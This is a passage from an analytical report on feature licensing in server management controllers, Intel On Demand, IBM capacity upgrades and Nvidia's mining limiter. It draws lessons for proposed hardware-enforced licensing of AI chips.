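HPE and Dell have also had a steady run of security flaws. Moore's survey of firmware from 40 vendors produced 123 confirmed findings, including 12 for Dell, 9 for Supermicro and 8 for HPE. These numbers are a poor way to rank the vendors because they partly reflect where he looked hardest. Moore generally found it easier to gain administrator access to a controller than to change its firmware, which is mild evidence that firmware signing helps.

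Security ratings can be a poor guide to how secure a license check is, because they are based on the threat from outsiders. The cve.yack.one page *Integrated Lights Out 6 Firmware* lists a critical flaw from December 2023 that let people bypass the login on iLO 5 and iLO 6. That flaw is little help to an owner who wants to avoid paying for a license, because the owner can already log in. A flaw that only an administrator can exploit gets a lower rating, but it could be what the owner needs to get around the license check.

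Dell's recent advisories include both types. Dell's *DSA-2026-113* (2026) covers a flaw that could let a highly privileged user run code on the controller, and *DSA-2026-187* (2026) covers one that could give a low-privileged user more access. An earlier advisory, *DSA-2025-246* (2025), announced fixes for iDRAC10 in version 1.20.50.50. *CVE-2026-63457* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes a flaw that could make HPE's iLO 6 stop responding. The table's last column is a judgment about licensing, which none of these advisories discusses.

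| Advisory | Controllers affected | Flaw | Fixed in | Use against a license check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supermicro, January 2026 | Selected X11 to X14 and H12 to H14 boards | Faulty check of firmware signatures | Version depends on the board | Plausible: an administrator could install altered firmware |
| Dell, March 2026 | iDRAC9 (14th to 16th generations) and iDRAC10 (17th) | Privileged user could run code | 7.00.00.181 (14th), 7.20.10.50 (15th and 16th), 1.20.25.00 (17th) | Possible, if the code could reach the license check |
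| Dell, April 2026 | iDRAC10, two versions | Low-privileged user could gain more access | 1.30.10.50 | Doubtful: the owner already has an administrator's login |
| INCIBE, August 2026 | iLO 6 before version 1.78 | Controller could stop responding | 1.78 | None |

Some flaws let an attacker change a controller's behavior without replacing its firmware. Moore describes one controller family that restored its settings from an unsigned backup file. An attacker could alter the file to install software that ran at every startup and survived a reset. The method worked on about four generations of hardware. To protect its license check, a vendor therefore has to verify everything the controller loads, including files, such as settings backups, that aren't firmware.

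Vendors also share code. Moore names Supermicro, Dell and Nvidia among the companies that build on OpenBMC, an open-source firmware project. In September 2026, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), a follow-up from runZero, disclosed critical flaws in how OpenBMC handles logins and privileges. Companies with quite different licensing schemes can therefore have the same firmware flaws.

### Evasion leaves few traces

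This research can prove that the tested versions had a flaw, but not how often anyone used it to avoid paying. Supermicro wasn't aware of any malicious use of the flaws it fixed in January 2026. For one of the September 2025 flaws, the vulnerability record at GCVE (2025) gives CISA's assessment of exploitation as "none", but CISA made it four days after the flaw became public. Both statements are also about attacks on victims. When a company unlocks a remote console on its own server, there is no victim to report it, and the only sign the vendor has is a missing sale.

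People have altered controller firmware on servers in use, but the known cases involve sabotage and intrusion, not license evasion. In 2021, researchers found iLOBleed, malware that ran inside iLO 4 and could wipe the server's disks. When an administrator tried to upgrade the firmware, iLOBleed faked the upgrade and remained installed. Altered firmware could report a false license status just as easily, so a vendor that audits customers by querying their controllers will miss anyone who has replaced the firmware. To catch them, the vendor would need hardware that reports which firmware is running and that the firmware can't influence.

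Neither Moore's list of controller research since 2013 nor the HPE and Dell advisories above include a public break of the current iLO or iDRAC license check. This is weak evidence that the checks are strong, because neither source would record a forged key that someone sold privately or posted on a forum. Researchers build reputations on flaws that endanger other people, and a way to get a free remote console could only hurt the vendor's sales. Publishing one could also draw a legal threat from the vendor. Attackers have little to gain too, whereas unlocking Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining could earn the hardware's owner money.

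Searching firmware for flaws is also getting easier. Moore used AI models to help analyze 282 firmware versions, and in one month they processed 38 billion tokens, the fragments of text that such models read and write. Few people would have put that much effort into a license check when human experts had to do all the work. Supermicro had sold boards with the shared secret for about five years before Kleissner's report. An observer in 2017 who knew of no break might reasonably have called the scheme secure, although one night's work could break it on every board.

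## Customer records: what buyers accept, resent and avoid

Vendors can't see most evasion, but customers sometimes describe it, along with their purchases and complaints, in support forums and in comments under product reviews. These records overrepresent problems, because an administrator whose key worked the first time has no reason to post. Continued sales don't show that customers consent to licensing. The individual cases are better evidence of what customers object to, which is sometimes the price but often the vendor's control over a machine they have already bought.

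### Two thousand licenses, managed by hand

In March 2014, a user with "some 2000" iLO Advanced licenses asked in a 2008 HP support thread, *Remove iLO License Key*, whether HP's configuration program could delete the old license keys and install a new one. Problems with HP's Insight Manager software had left the user's team managing the licenses by hand, and the team was moving to one shared key for every system. Another user suggested skipping the deletion, since a new key would probably overwrite the old one.

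The user complained about the work of keeping track of the keys, not about the price or about having to pay for the console at all. This is fairly good evidence that one large customer accepted feature licensing, though the license it accepted never expired.

According to HPE, iLO 7 no longer supports the family of configuration programs that people in this thread relied on, or the command-line login that some users recommended for deleting keys. Customers can still automate license changes through the newer Redfish interface, but they have to rewrite their scripts.

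A reader of ServeTheHome's iLO 6 review reported buying the upgrade for 74 MicroServers, mainly for its group firmware updates. HPE's group functions were part of iLO Federation, which iLO 7 lacks, so this buyer may not be able to buy the same feature for the next generation of servers.

### Old licenses and new servers

In October 2006, a customer who owned five iLO licenses asked how to remove the keys from servers they were retiring and move them to new machines (afointWPI, 2006, *iLO Advanced Pack License Key Questions*). One user replied that there was no option for removing a key and suggested a factory reset. Another pointed out that HP's terms didn't allow a transfer anyway.

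The controllers didn't report to HP, so someone who wanted to cheat wouldn't have needed to ask. The customer seems to have been trying to use five licenses on no more than five servers, but HP's terms forbade even that.

In *ILO2 from G5 on a G7* (2011), a customer was replacing more than 100 licensed servers with 49 new ones. The customer knew that the license agreement barred transfers but had found an HP answer saying that licenses "can be used on future generations of product". Another user explained that this answer referred to compatibility, not to moving a license already in use. The customer had already paid for more than 100 licenses and would have to buy 49 more or do without.

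Both customers had paid HP's price without any recorded complaint. They thought they had bought the right to use a function on a certain number of servers, but HP had sold it to them for use on particular servers. A buyer might not notice the difference until the servers were due for replacement, several years after agreeing to the terms.

### Trial licenses lost during updates

In August 2012, a customer setting up new ProLiant servers reported that two of them had lost the iLO license from HP's trial key (*iLO evaluation key doesn't work after firmware upgrade*, 2012). One lost it as soon as the customer ran HP's update disc, before any update had started. The other lost it within ten minutes of booting HP's setup software. When the customer entered the key again, the controller rejected it as invalid.

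Another user suggested that the trial key had expired, but the servers were new and had accepted the key shortly before. Someone else reported the same problem in 2014. A bug in HP's software seems the most likely explanation, although nobody from HP confirmed it in the thread.

The customer found two ways around the problem. One was to postpone all firmware updates until the servers were ready for production, so that the trial licenses would last through installation. The other was to copy a license key that had come preinstalled on an HP storage system. The key came from an iLO 2 controller but also worked on servers with iLO 3 and iLO 4.

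HP's keys were therefore not locked to one machine, at least on these products, and a customer could copy one between generations without special skill. The customer had started with a legitimate trial and turned to a copied key when the trial failed. The decision to postpone updates is also a security concern, since owners have a reason to avoid an update if they might lose a license by installing it.

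### The Hitachi server

Another failure, which was harder to fix, involved a license that the customer had paid for. Sou Saechao, a hardware test engineer, describes the case in *Reverting from a Hitachi HA820 server to an HPE DL380 Gen 10 server*. The machine was an HPE DL380 Gen10 with an iLO Advanced license. For testing, someone converted the server to an HA820, the equivalent model under Hitachi's brand. The license was then inactive, and Saechao couldn't add it again.

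Saechao worked with HPE's support team to turn the Hitachi-branded machine back into an HPE server. They first reset iLO, which erased its network settings and user accounts but didn't restore the license. They then installed HPE's own iLO and boot firmware. The machine accepted the firmware, but the license still didn't work.

The next attempt required opening the server. They turned the power off, flipped a maintenance switch on the motherboard, started the server to clear its stored settings, then turned it off again and flipped the switch back. They also disconnected the power and held down the power button to drain any charge. This didn't work either. An HPE technician eventually replaced the motherboard, which solved the problem.

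The converted board had probably stored its Hitachi identity somewhere that neither the resets nor the new firmware could change, and iLO rejected the license because of that identity. Saechao concluded only that either the server could not be converted back or the support team lacked the experience to do it.

The customer lost this license as a side effect of a change to the machine's identity, not because HPE had revoked it or it had expired. HPE's support staff couldn't restore it without new hardware. Saechao doesn't report any trouble running the server, so the loss was some remote management functions and a good deal of time. If the license had been designed to fail closed, the same fault would have made the server unusable until the technician arrived. Even a new board might not have helped if the license had been locked to the old one, as Supermicro's are.

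### Keys for £20

Home users see the same license differently because they often buy old servers cheaply. In the home-automation forum thread *HP Microserver Gen 8?*, Lucas asked about an HP MicroServer that cost about €200 in Germany. He wanted to manage a machine in his parents' house remotely, and iLO was the main attraction. One owner praised the server but told him to forget iLO because the full license cost much more than the machine.

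Another owner said keys were available online for about £20, roughly a tenth or less of the official price the first owner gave. The official price makes more sense for a company with a distant data center than for someone who can walk over to the server.

The low price worried other people in the discussion. One asked whether buying a key this way was legitimate and whether these were "grey market licenses", meaning genuine licenses sold outside the vendor's approved channels. Another first mistook the question for a request for something illegal, then apologized and agreed the offer was questionable.

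A cheap key might be a genuine license left over from a canceled project, a copy of the key from a retired server, or a company's leaked volume key, which the seller could sell to any number of people. The last two seem more likely at £20, since someone with a single unused license would have reason to ask for more. But demand from hobbyists might be so weak that even a genuine license would sell cheaply.

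Testing a key won't show the buyer whether it is legitimate, because an HPE controller would probably accept all of these keys. The forum users therefore had to judge the offer by its price, and at least two of them were uneasy about the offer. Some people evidently care whether a license is legitimate even when the device can't detect the difference, although those who don't care are less likely to discuss it in public.

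### Doing without

Most of the owners in that discussion got by without the license. One had run the server since 2013 and used iLO only to install the operating system. Another had written a small program to pass the server's status from iLO to his home-automation system, which worked on his unlicensed controller. The free functions covered these owners' daily work, and the lack of a license mattered only on the rare occasions when they needed the screen.

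Companies can avoid buying a license separately by choosing hardware that includes one, such as HPE's Synergy modules or Dell's XE servers. They still pay for it in the server's price, but nobody has to approve another order or handle a key.

Switching vendors because of licensing is harder to measure. A commenter under ServeTheHome's review thought Supermicro had been gaining market share partly because it didn't charge extra for functions already in the machine. Supermicro does charge for some remote updates, so the commenter was wrong about the policy and may be wrong about the market share too. Buyers also choose servers for price, delivery times and processors, so a change in market share can't show how much licensing mattered.

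### HP's 2014 limits on firmware

In February 2014, HP gave customers a few days' notice that, from February 19, it would provide firmware updates for ProLiant servers only to those with a valid warranty, service plan or support agreement. HP restricted the download and the server didn't check anything, so this wasn't a feature license. Firmware that customers had already installed kept working. But the reaction is useful evidence of how buyers respond when a vendor tightens the terms for machines they already own.

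HP vice president Mary McCoy called the firmware "valuable intellectual property" and denied that HP was trying to force customers to buy extended coverage, TechRadar reported. HP soon had to clarify the policy after a "significant negative backlash", according to *HP Clarifies New Firmware Policy for ProLiant Users* (Burt, 2014). *The Continuing Story of HP's Lessons in Business Communication Around Selling Firmware* (Trent, 2014) reports that more than 30 customers complained under McCoy's post and that many had already decided to buy servers elsewhere. Trent gave no figures for those decisions, however, and people who threaten to leave in a comment don't always do so.

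The cost was often small. In *HP's Sudden Firmware Update Policy Revision Shakes Customer Trust*, Wayne Rash (2014) expected to pay about $70 a year for the newer of his two ProLiant servers once its warranty ended. The older one hadn't had a meaningful update in years. Rash could afford the charge and thought HP had good reasons to require a support agreement, but he objected to the short notice and to HP applying the rule to servers that people had bought under different assumptions. He suggested limiting the rule to new servers, or at least starting it at the beginning of a budget year.

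A comment on Aidan Finn's blog supports this reading. The commenter already paid for extended warranties on his older HP servers, so the rule would have cost him little or nothing, but he still called it archaic. He asked whether HP expected him to install iLO firmware on a Dell. He couldn't see what HP was protecting, since one company's firmware is useless on another's controller.

Independent resellers had more at stake, because a used server without a warranty is worth less if its buyer can't get updates. Joe Marion of ASCDI, a trade association for resellers, said the group had contacted HP about the consequences and hadn't heard back.

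Some of the resentment lasted. In January 2015, a customer complained in *Proliant Service Support Pack* (2015) about needing an extended warranty to download a fix for HP's own faulty code, and called this a strong reason to recommend Cisco's servers. About a decade later, a ServeTheHome commenter said he had left HPE because it required a support contract for current security updates. He also compared paying for iLO features to buying a Mercedes and then being charged for power windows. Both customers thought they had already paid for what HP wanted to sell them. They have a good argument about security fixes, since a customer who refuses to pay is left with a known flaw.

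### Replacing the vendor's firmware

An owner can also avoid an iLO or iDRAC license by running other firmware on the controller. The main alternative is the open-source OpenBMC, which HPE and Dell have both offered on some servers, but on very different terms.

HPE's *OpenBMC* describes the company's program, which is designed for service providers and covers select ProLiant servers. HPE advises customers to consider it only if they have engineers who can build and maintain the firmware, the ability to sign it, and a dedicated security officer. Few companies that only want a free remote console would meet these conditions.

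Owners also need a way past the root of trust, which normally rejects firmware that HPE hasn't signed. HPE added a security chip to the system board for iLO 6 to enable what it calls "transfer of ownership". The owner creates a key pair, and after the transfer, the controller accepts firmware signed with the private key. Older servers lacked this option. HPE engineer Mike Garrett told other developers in *Hello to OpenBMC Team* (2020) that the Gen10 servers HPE was using for OpenBMC work were modified versions of the ones it sold.

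9elements' *Canopy BMC* (2026) is a version of OpenBMC for HPE's Gen11 servers, and owners sign it with the private key from their own transfer. In March 2026, its developers could read the server's sensors, control its fans and switch it on and off, but Canopy (2026) listed the remote console among the features still to come. An owner who installed Canopy then to escape the iLO license would have lost the function that the license unlocks. By April, the developers were testing the console on a real server and planned a release for general use in June.

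Once OpenBMC replaces iLO, no iLO software is running to check a license or provide the licensed functions. HPE says customers can easily switch back, but doesn't say whether an iLO Advanced license bought before the switch will still work. Given Saechao's experience with the Hitachi server, a careful customer would get an answer in writing before switching.

Dell kept much more control over its version of OpenBMC, Open Server Manager, which ran on a few models for cloud providers. In 2023, Dell offered it to "select customers by invitation only". Dell signed the firmware itself, and according to Dell's *Enabling Open Embedded Systems Management on PowerEdge Servers*, the root of trust ensured that only Dell's version would run. Customers could read OpenBMC's public source code but couldn't install a version they had changed.

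Open Server Manager also needed its own license, which Dell describes as perpetual and covering every feature. In the 2023 version, those features included the virtual console and virtual media. Dell had to enable the software at the factory, so the owner of an ordinary PowerEdge server couldn't add it later. A customer who converts a server from Open Server Manager to iDRAC10 gets only the free Core tier and has to buy a higher tier to get the virtual console and virtual media back.

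Many of these customers now face that choice. Dell's *Open Server Manager built on OpenBMC™ 3.0.2 Release Notes* announces that the product has reached end of life and recommends converting to iDRAC10. Dell's terms still determine which functions these customers keep, whatever price they negotiate.

Companies that want open firmware mostly give reasons other than the license fee. Cloudflare's *Is this thing on?* reports that open code let its engineers fix problems starting servers. OSFC's *Open firmware on your infrastructure, not only for hyperscalers* says that Criteo, an advertising company with more than 40,000 servers, faced daily operational problems that it thought open firmware could solve or reduce. In *OSFC, a unique conference to support open-source firmware initiatives*, Criteo engineers Minet, Astier and Velu describe helping to start the OpenBMC work on ProLiant servers. They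 also complain that they spend more time working around vendors' tools than building their own.

Criteo also has a financial reason, because it resells its old servers and wants to be able to transfer control of the controller's root of trust to the next owner. It makes a similar complaint about processor fusing, a permanent setting that can tie a processor to one manufacturer's firmware. It argues that the industry could keep the security without destroying the resale value.

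Smaller groups want the same thing but have fewer resources. *OpenBMC for Supermicro x11ssh* (2025), presented at the Zarhus Developers Meetup, describes an effort by developers to put OpenBMC on an older Supermicro board, under the slogan "Reclaim your server!" Boards of that generation often accepted unsigned firmware, the weakness Eclypsium had criticized.

Buyers who want control over their servers' firmware have to do a lot of work to get it. The French cloud provider Scaleway has more than 100,000 servers and thousands of GPUs. *OpenBMC at Cloud Scale*, by Scaleway engineer Gauthier Carpentier, describes testing firmware on early prototypes, reorganizing several teams and running OpenBMC alongside the vendors' firmware. A company of that size could probably negotiate a low price for iLO or iDRAC licenses, so the fee alone is unlikely to justify the work. Scaleway's stated aim was "firmware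 autonomy", which a cheaper license wouldn't have provided.

HPE's transfer of ownership gives such customers much of what they want, because the hardware still checks signatures but the owner decides whose signatures it accepts. It also suits HPE, which loses at most the price of a license. A government that licensed AI chips couldn't offer owners the same freedom unless it put the license check somewhere the owners' firmware couldn't reach.

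## Market comparisons: licensed functions in Intel, IBM and Nvidia processors

Intel put a license check inside the processor, where an owner's firmware can't reach it. In November 2022 it announced details of Intel On Demand, under which some Xeon server processors contained working circuits that stayed off until the customer paid for them. The paper *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a report from RAND, a US research organization, that proposed reducing an AI chip to 1 percent of its performance when its license expires and compared this to Intel On Demand as a commercially viable product. Intel had apparently abandoned On Demand by the time the paper appeared in April 2026.

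A product can fail for reasons unrelated to its license check, and buyers sometimes accept paid activation. IBM has long charged mainframe customers to switch on processors already in their machines. In 2021, Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining, a use that earned the owner money.

### Intel's second attempt

In 2010, Intel sold a cheap desktop processor, the Pentium G6951, with part of its cache (fast memory on the chip) disabled, along with Hyper-Threading, which lets one core work on two streams of instructions at once. According to TechPowerUp, owners could pay $50 to unlock both. Intel dropped the program, called the Upgrade Service, the following year.

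The Xeon scheme first became public on September 24, 2021, when Intel engineer David Box sent Linux developers a driver for what Intel then called Software Defined Silicon. Box (2021), in *[PATCH 1/2] Documentation* described the scheme as a way to activate processor features after manufacture. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, didn't comment on the business model but objected to the code. He warned that the driver would attach itself to any machine that loaded it, even one without the right hardware. Intel reworked the driver, and it became part of Linux 5.18.

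Phoronix's *Intel On Demand Driver Ready To Activate Your Licensed CPU Features*, a December 2022 article, reports that Intel had explained the renamed scheme a month earlier but hadn't announced prices. Most of the locked functions were accelerators, circuits that do one kind of work faster or with less power than the processor's general-purpose cores. On some fourth-generation Xeons, Intel charged for these:

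- QuickAssist Technology, which compresses and encrypts data
- Data Streaming Accelerator, which moves data around the server
- Dynamic Load Balancer, which distributes work among the cores
- In-Memory Analytics Accelerator, which speeds up database queries
- Software Guard Extensions with a 512 GB capacity, which encrypts protected regions of memory

Intel grouped the accelerators into bundles, according to *Intel On Demand*, a page from the German server maker Thomas-Krenn. In the fifth generation, Intel added a feature for managing groups of drives and sold one version of it only through On Demand.

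An Intel On Demand processor without a license still ran any ordinary program. Its cores could also compress data or search a database, but more slowly than the licensed accelerators. On Demand therefore failed open, like the iLO and iDRAC tiers.

According to Intel's product page, customers could buy a permanent license, either at the factory or later, or pay based on use. Supermicro sold only the permanent license, Lenovo offered both options, and HPE offered only pay-per-use, through its GreenLake service.

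### A license that the processor checks

Lenovo's *Enable Intel® On Demand* describes how to activate licensed processor features on one server model. The customer chooses the features and receives an authorization code by email. She looks up the processor's unique number in the server's management controller. On Lenovo's website, she enters the code, the server's serial number and the processor's number, and downloads an activation key. She uploads the key through the controller's licensing page, cuts the server's power and restores it. The accelerators work after the restart.

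Most of this resembles licensing an iDRAC. In Lenovo's sample output, the processor licenses appear in the same list as a license for the management controller itself. But the controller only delivers the processor license. Box (2022), in *[PATCH 0/3] Intel Software Defined Silicon*, explains that the processor stores a certificate, uses it to authenticate the license, and updates its own configuration. An owner who altered the controller's firmware, as Binarly did on Supermicro boards, could stop a license from reaching the processor but couldn't make the processor accept a forged one.

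Intel's technical documents describe a signed license issued for one specific processor. The processor also counts failed license installations between restarts. A three-bit field holds the maximum, so an attacker would get at most seven failures before having to cut the power. Lenovo's *Enable Intel® On Demand Troubleshooting* lists an error message for a license issued for a different processor. As documented, this design is much stronger than a 25-character key that works on many servers.

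Intel designed its licensing system for a small number of long-lived licenses. The memory that stores them can be updated only a limited number of times, and the processor reports when 50, 75 and 90 percent of those updates have been used. The memory can also fill up, and Lenovo tells customers to contact support if it does. An AI chip that needed a new license every week would need more durable storage, or a way to renew a license without writing to permanent memory each time.

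Intel's published license format has no field for an expiry date, and Lenovo's sample output shows "N/A" as the date for the processor licenses. Even the usage-based license appears to have only recorded use for billing. The processor kept a counter for each metered feature, by default in seconds, and another for its total powered-on time. A provider could request a signed fingerprint of the stored readings, which would make it hard for a customer to report false ones. Metering AI computation would require something similar. But On Demand is a poor precedent for a chip that stops when its license runs out, because nothing in the published design disables a feature on a set date.

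Lenovo also let customers move features to a replacement processor. The customer had to note the old processor's number before removing it, then enter both numbers on the website to get a new key. The published procedure has no step that disables the old processor or proves that it is broken, and uploading a report of each processor's licenses was optional. Unless Lenovo made checks that it didn't publish, a dishonest customer might have been able to claim a failure and keep two licensed processors, a risk Lenovo could accept for a database accelerator.

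### "Silicon user already owns"

On November 27, 2022, kernel developer Pavel Machek replied to another set of Intel's Linux patches, asking whether they were for "unlocking features on silicon user already owns" and calling that "rather user hostile" (Machek, 2022, *Re*). According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, this was the server industry's main complaint, because Intel seemed to be charging customers twice for accelerators in processors they had already bought.

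Whether customers paid twice depends on what the first price covered. Readers of LWN, a Linux news site, argued about this in early 2022, before Intel had announced its terms. In *Comments on "Thoughts on software-defined silicon"*, a reader called atnot said that chipmakers already disable working parts of most of their cheaper models. Atnot also said that each chip costs only tens of dollars to make and that most of the expense is in the design. If so, buyers who want the extra features pay more of the design cost, while others get a cheaper chip and can add the features later by buying a license.

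Another reader, geert, argued that a cloud company can rent unused capacity to someone else, whereas a locked part of a chip uses up scarce materials and benefits nobody. This is a good objection to the waste, but it doesn't show that the customer overpaid. A buyer would have to check that by comparing the price of a locked Xeon with the prices of similar processors, and Intel hadn't published the On Demand prices when Machek complained.

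A reader called gnb thought the important difference was whether Intel could revoke a feature or let it expire, and suspected that other readers feared a move toward renting. That fear had some basis, since Intel did introduce a usage charge. Customers who rent through GreenLake may mind less, though, because they don't expect to own everything in the rack.

The most informative comment came from someone who had worked for a hardware company that used signed certificates to enable features. In every product cycle, the commenter said, manufacturers that built the hardware into their own products negotiated until the company included the features for everyone. End users hardly ever installed a certificate, and the lock mainly gave salespeople something to concede in negotiations. This is one person's memory of an unnamed company, but it describes how a large buyer might respond to feature licensing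 without complaining in public.

### One archived repository, several headlines

According to TechSpot, Intel archived its public On Demand repository on November 10, 2025, so nobody can add to it. Michael Larabel of Phoronix noticed this and saw that Intel had also removed most of its web pages about the scheme. Tom's Hardware, TechSpot and HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* all credit Phoronix, so they don't independently confirm what he found. According to TechRadar, Intel gave little public explanation.

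A copy of the On Demand repository contains only documents on the license format, the usage meter and the interface, although Tom's Hardware says the repository contains the software needed to support On Demand. The driver is in Linux, so archiving the repository does not affect it. The archiving is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company might also stop editing documents that are finished.

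The newer processors are better evidence. HotHardware reports that Intel's Xeon 6 and 600-series processors don't have On Demand, and Intel's product page is consistent with this, listing only the fourth and fifth generations. Together with the missing web pages, this makes it very likely that Intel has ended the scheme, even without an announcement.

Customers who bought permanent licenses should keep their features, since the processor stores the license and needs no further permission. But a customer whose processor fails needs a new key, which only the vendor's licensing service can issue. That service has to outlast the product by years for customers to keep what they paid for. If licenses expire, closing the service would eventually affect every chip, even those that never failed.

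### Why Intel may have stopped

TechRadar blames customers, reporting that they rejected paying for dormant silicon and that cloud companies refused the fees. This is plausible, because cloud companies buy in large volumes and can negotiate. Tom's Hardware says it's unclear whether On Demand was ever widely adopted. Sales figures or an account from a large buyer would help, but Intel doesn't appear to have published any figures. Linux developers' dislike of the scheme may not reflect the views of people who buy servers.

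Customers may not have wanted the accelerators. A program gets nothing from QuickAssist until someone changes or configures it to send its compression work there, and a company unwilling to do that for a free accelerator wouldn't pay for one. The lock probably made the problem worse, because programmers have less reason to support a circuit that is switched off in many of their users' machines, and the resulting lack of software gives users less reason to pay for it. TechRadar also describes Intel's maintenance of the scheme as sparse.

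Intel was also short of money. In August 2024 it announced that it would cut more than 15 percent of its workforce, and it made further large cuts in 2025. On Demand needed a licensing service, agreements with server makers and staff to support both. Those overheads would have made such a small product easy to cut, even if its few customers were happy.

Buyers could avoid Intel's terms by choosing a higher Xeon model with the accelerators already enabled, or a server with processors from AMD, Intel's main rival. Several LWN readers expected competition to hurt Intel, and one called a viable AMD the best defense against such fees.

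Intel's withdrawal of On Demand is good evidence that the program didn't earn enough for Intel to continue it. It is much weaker evidence that customers reject licensed processors on principle, because customers who resent the charge and customers who don't need the accelerators both decline to buy. Measuring how many owners of newer Xeons use the accelerators, now that Intel doesn't sell separate licenses for them, could help tell these groups apart. A large increase in use would suggest that the charge had been the obstacle. None of these explanations involves a failure of the license check.

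### IBM's spare processors

IBM's mainframes, large computers that many banks and governments use to process transactions, often contain more processors than the customer has paid to use. When a customer orders more capacity from IBM, the machine's firmware switches on processors already installed. Some upgrades are permanent and others are temporary. For example, IBM bills one temporary upgrade by the day for busy periods, and a backup option lets a customer run spare processors for up to 90 days after a disaster at another site.

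IBM withholds general computing power, so its scheme is closer to an AI-chip license than Intel's was. IBM's temporary upgrades show that a vendor can sell processing capacity for a limited period to customers who depend on it. However, the processors the customer has permanently paid for keep running when a temporary upgrade ends.

IBM has sold upgrades of this kind for more than 20 years, and the general practice is older. One LWN reader recalled an employer that leased an IBM System/370 mainframe "many decades ago". When the company wanted more memory, it agreed to a higher monthly fee and someone moved a jumper, a small connector on a circuit board. The reader didn't mind because the company was renting the machine. Another reader described IBM's charges in the 1970s as a ransom made possible by an effective monopoly. Both accounts are personal memories. Intel's customers had the same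 disagreement about On Demand.

IBM enforces its processor limits partly by technical means and partly by contract. It keeps ownership of the controlling firmware, which it calls Licensed Internal Code, even when a customer buys the machine, so a customer who altered the firmware to switch on more processors would breach a license. The change would also be hard to hide, because mainframes commonly have a support connection to IBM, and IBM's technicians maintain many of them. Customers depend on IBM for the operating system too. A bank that cheated would risk losing the support and software for its payment system to save the price of an upgrade, so IBM's check doesn't have to withstand a very determined attack.

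Some mainframe customers benefit from keeping processors off, because they have spare capacity on site without paying software charges on it. IBM and other companies charge for much mainframe software according to the machine's capacity or use, so activating every processor could raise a customer's software bill. Intel's customers, by contrast, gained nothing from a locked accelerator once they had bought the processor.

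### Nvidia's limit on mining

In early 2021, Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on a new graphics card to influence who bought it. People were buying its cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid its miners for doing large numbers of calculations, and gamers were struggling to find cards. On February 18, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that the driver for the new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and roughly halve its speed.

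Nvidia also had a commercial reason for the limit. On the same day, it announced a separate line of processors for miners. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Reduces RTX 3060 ETH Performance By 50%, Intros Mining GPUs* (2021) notes that the company had sold mining-specific products before. According to The Block's *Nvidia weakens potential hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners* (2021), such products brought in $150 million in the first quarter of 2021. The limit helped Nvidia sell one product to gamers and another to miners, whether or not that was its main purpose.

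In May, Nvidia extended the limit to three more models. Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* said the limit would apply to newly manufactured cards. People who already owned those models lost nothing, so Nvidia avoided the kind of anger HP caused in 2014 by changing the terms for existing servers. But miners could also keep using the unrestricted cards they had already bought.

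Nvidia's mining limiter wasn't a feature license, because miners couldn't pay to remove it. Nvidia was restricting one use of a general-purpose processor, so its software had to distinguish that use from anything else a customer might run. In that respect, the limiter is closer to some goals of AI policy than Intel On Demand or IBM's upgrades are.

AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* predicted the main weakness of the hash-rate limit in February 2021. If the driver enforced the limit, miners would need to defeat only one driver to unlock every RTX 3060, much as one extracted secret had been enough to unlock five years of Supermicro boards. Nvidia replied that the check also involved the card's firmware and the chip itself.

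The RTX 3060's mining limit failed within weeks, when Nvidia mistakenly released a test driver without it. By May 2022, mining software could run the later cards at full speed. Ethereum stopped using miners that September, which removed the reason for the limit. Nvidia had therefore slowed some miners for about a year. It's hard to tell how many more cards reached gamers as a result, because the price of Ethereum also affected how many cards miners wanted.

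### What each company withheld, and from whom

| | Intel On Demand | IBM capacity on demand | Nvidia mining limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withheld | Accelerators and a few other features | Whole processors | About half the speed of one use |
| Way to unlock it | A one-time or usage-based payment | A permanent or temporary upgrade | None for sale |
| Typical buyer | Companies and cloud providers | Large organizations with IBM contracts | Anyone who could find a card in a shop |
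| Alternatives | Other Xeons, AMD, or running the work on ordinary cores | A long and risky move to another system | Older cards, AMD's cards, or Nvidia's mining products |
| How long it lasted | About three years | More than 20 years | About a year before miners fully defeated it |

IBM withheld the most valuable function, yet its scheme has lasted the longest, so customers apparently don't judge these schemes only by how much the vendor locks. Intel locked less but had a harder time selling its scheme, which offered a feature customers could do without. IBM's customers need the extra capacity when they order it, and they often run programs written over decades for IBM's machines, so they can't easily switch vendors. Their continued payments may reflect satisfaction, dependence or both.

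Nvidia's buyers also had alternatives, but many still wanted the restricted card because they could profit from removing the limit. Nvidia had no continuing contract with most of them and often didn't know who they were. IBM can threaten to withdraw support from a bank that violates its license, but a miner who bought cards at retail had little to lose beyond the warranty.

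## Design studies: what a license for AI chips would have to enforce

An AI-chip license would have to hold up against owners who are more like Nvidia's cryptocurrency-mining customers than IBM's bank customers. It would also have to stop the machine's main work when permission runs out, which no iLO or iDRAC tier does. Since 2024, researchers have described in some detail how offline licensing could do this.

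### A license, a meter and a throttle

Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND working paper from January 2024, proposed licensing as a way to control AI chips and analyzed how attackers might defeat it. Their scheme has three parts: the license, a meter that measures how much the chip is used, and a throttle that slows or stops it. In outline, it would work like this:

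1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number and asks for permission to use it.
2. If the regulator approves, it writes a small file that names the chip and an amount of work, and signs the file with its private key.
3. The owner loads the file onto the chip, which checks the signature and the identity number.
4. If both are correct, the chip adds the allowance to its meter and counts down as it works.
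5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip slows or stops until the owner loads another license.

The chip never has to go online, so an owner could carry licenses into an isolated data center on a USB drive, as Dell's customers can. If the regulator refuses to renew a smuggled chip's license, the chip will stop once it has used up its allowance and any unused licenses the owner has saved.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests that a chip without a valid license could shut down, run more slowly, or lose a single ability, such as moving data to and from its memory. Slowing the chip instead of shutting it down would let an honest owner whose paperwork is late save work in progress, but a smuggler with enough slowed chips could still do some useful computing.

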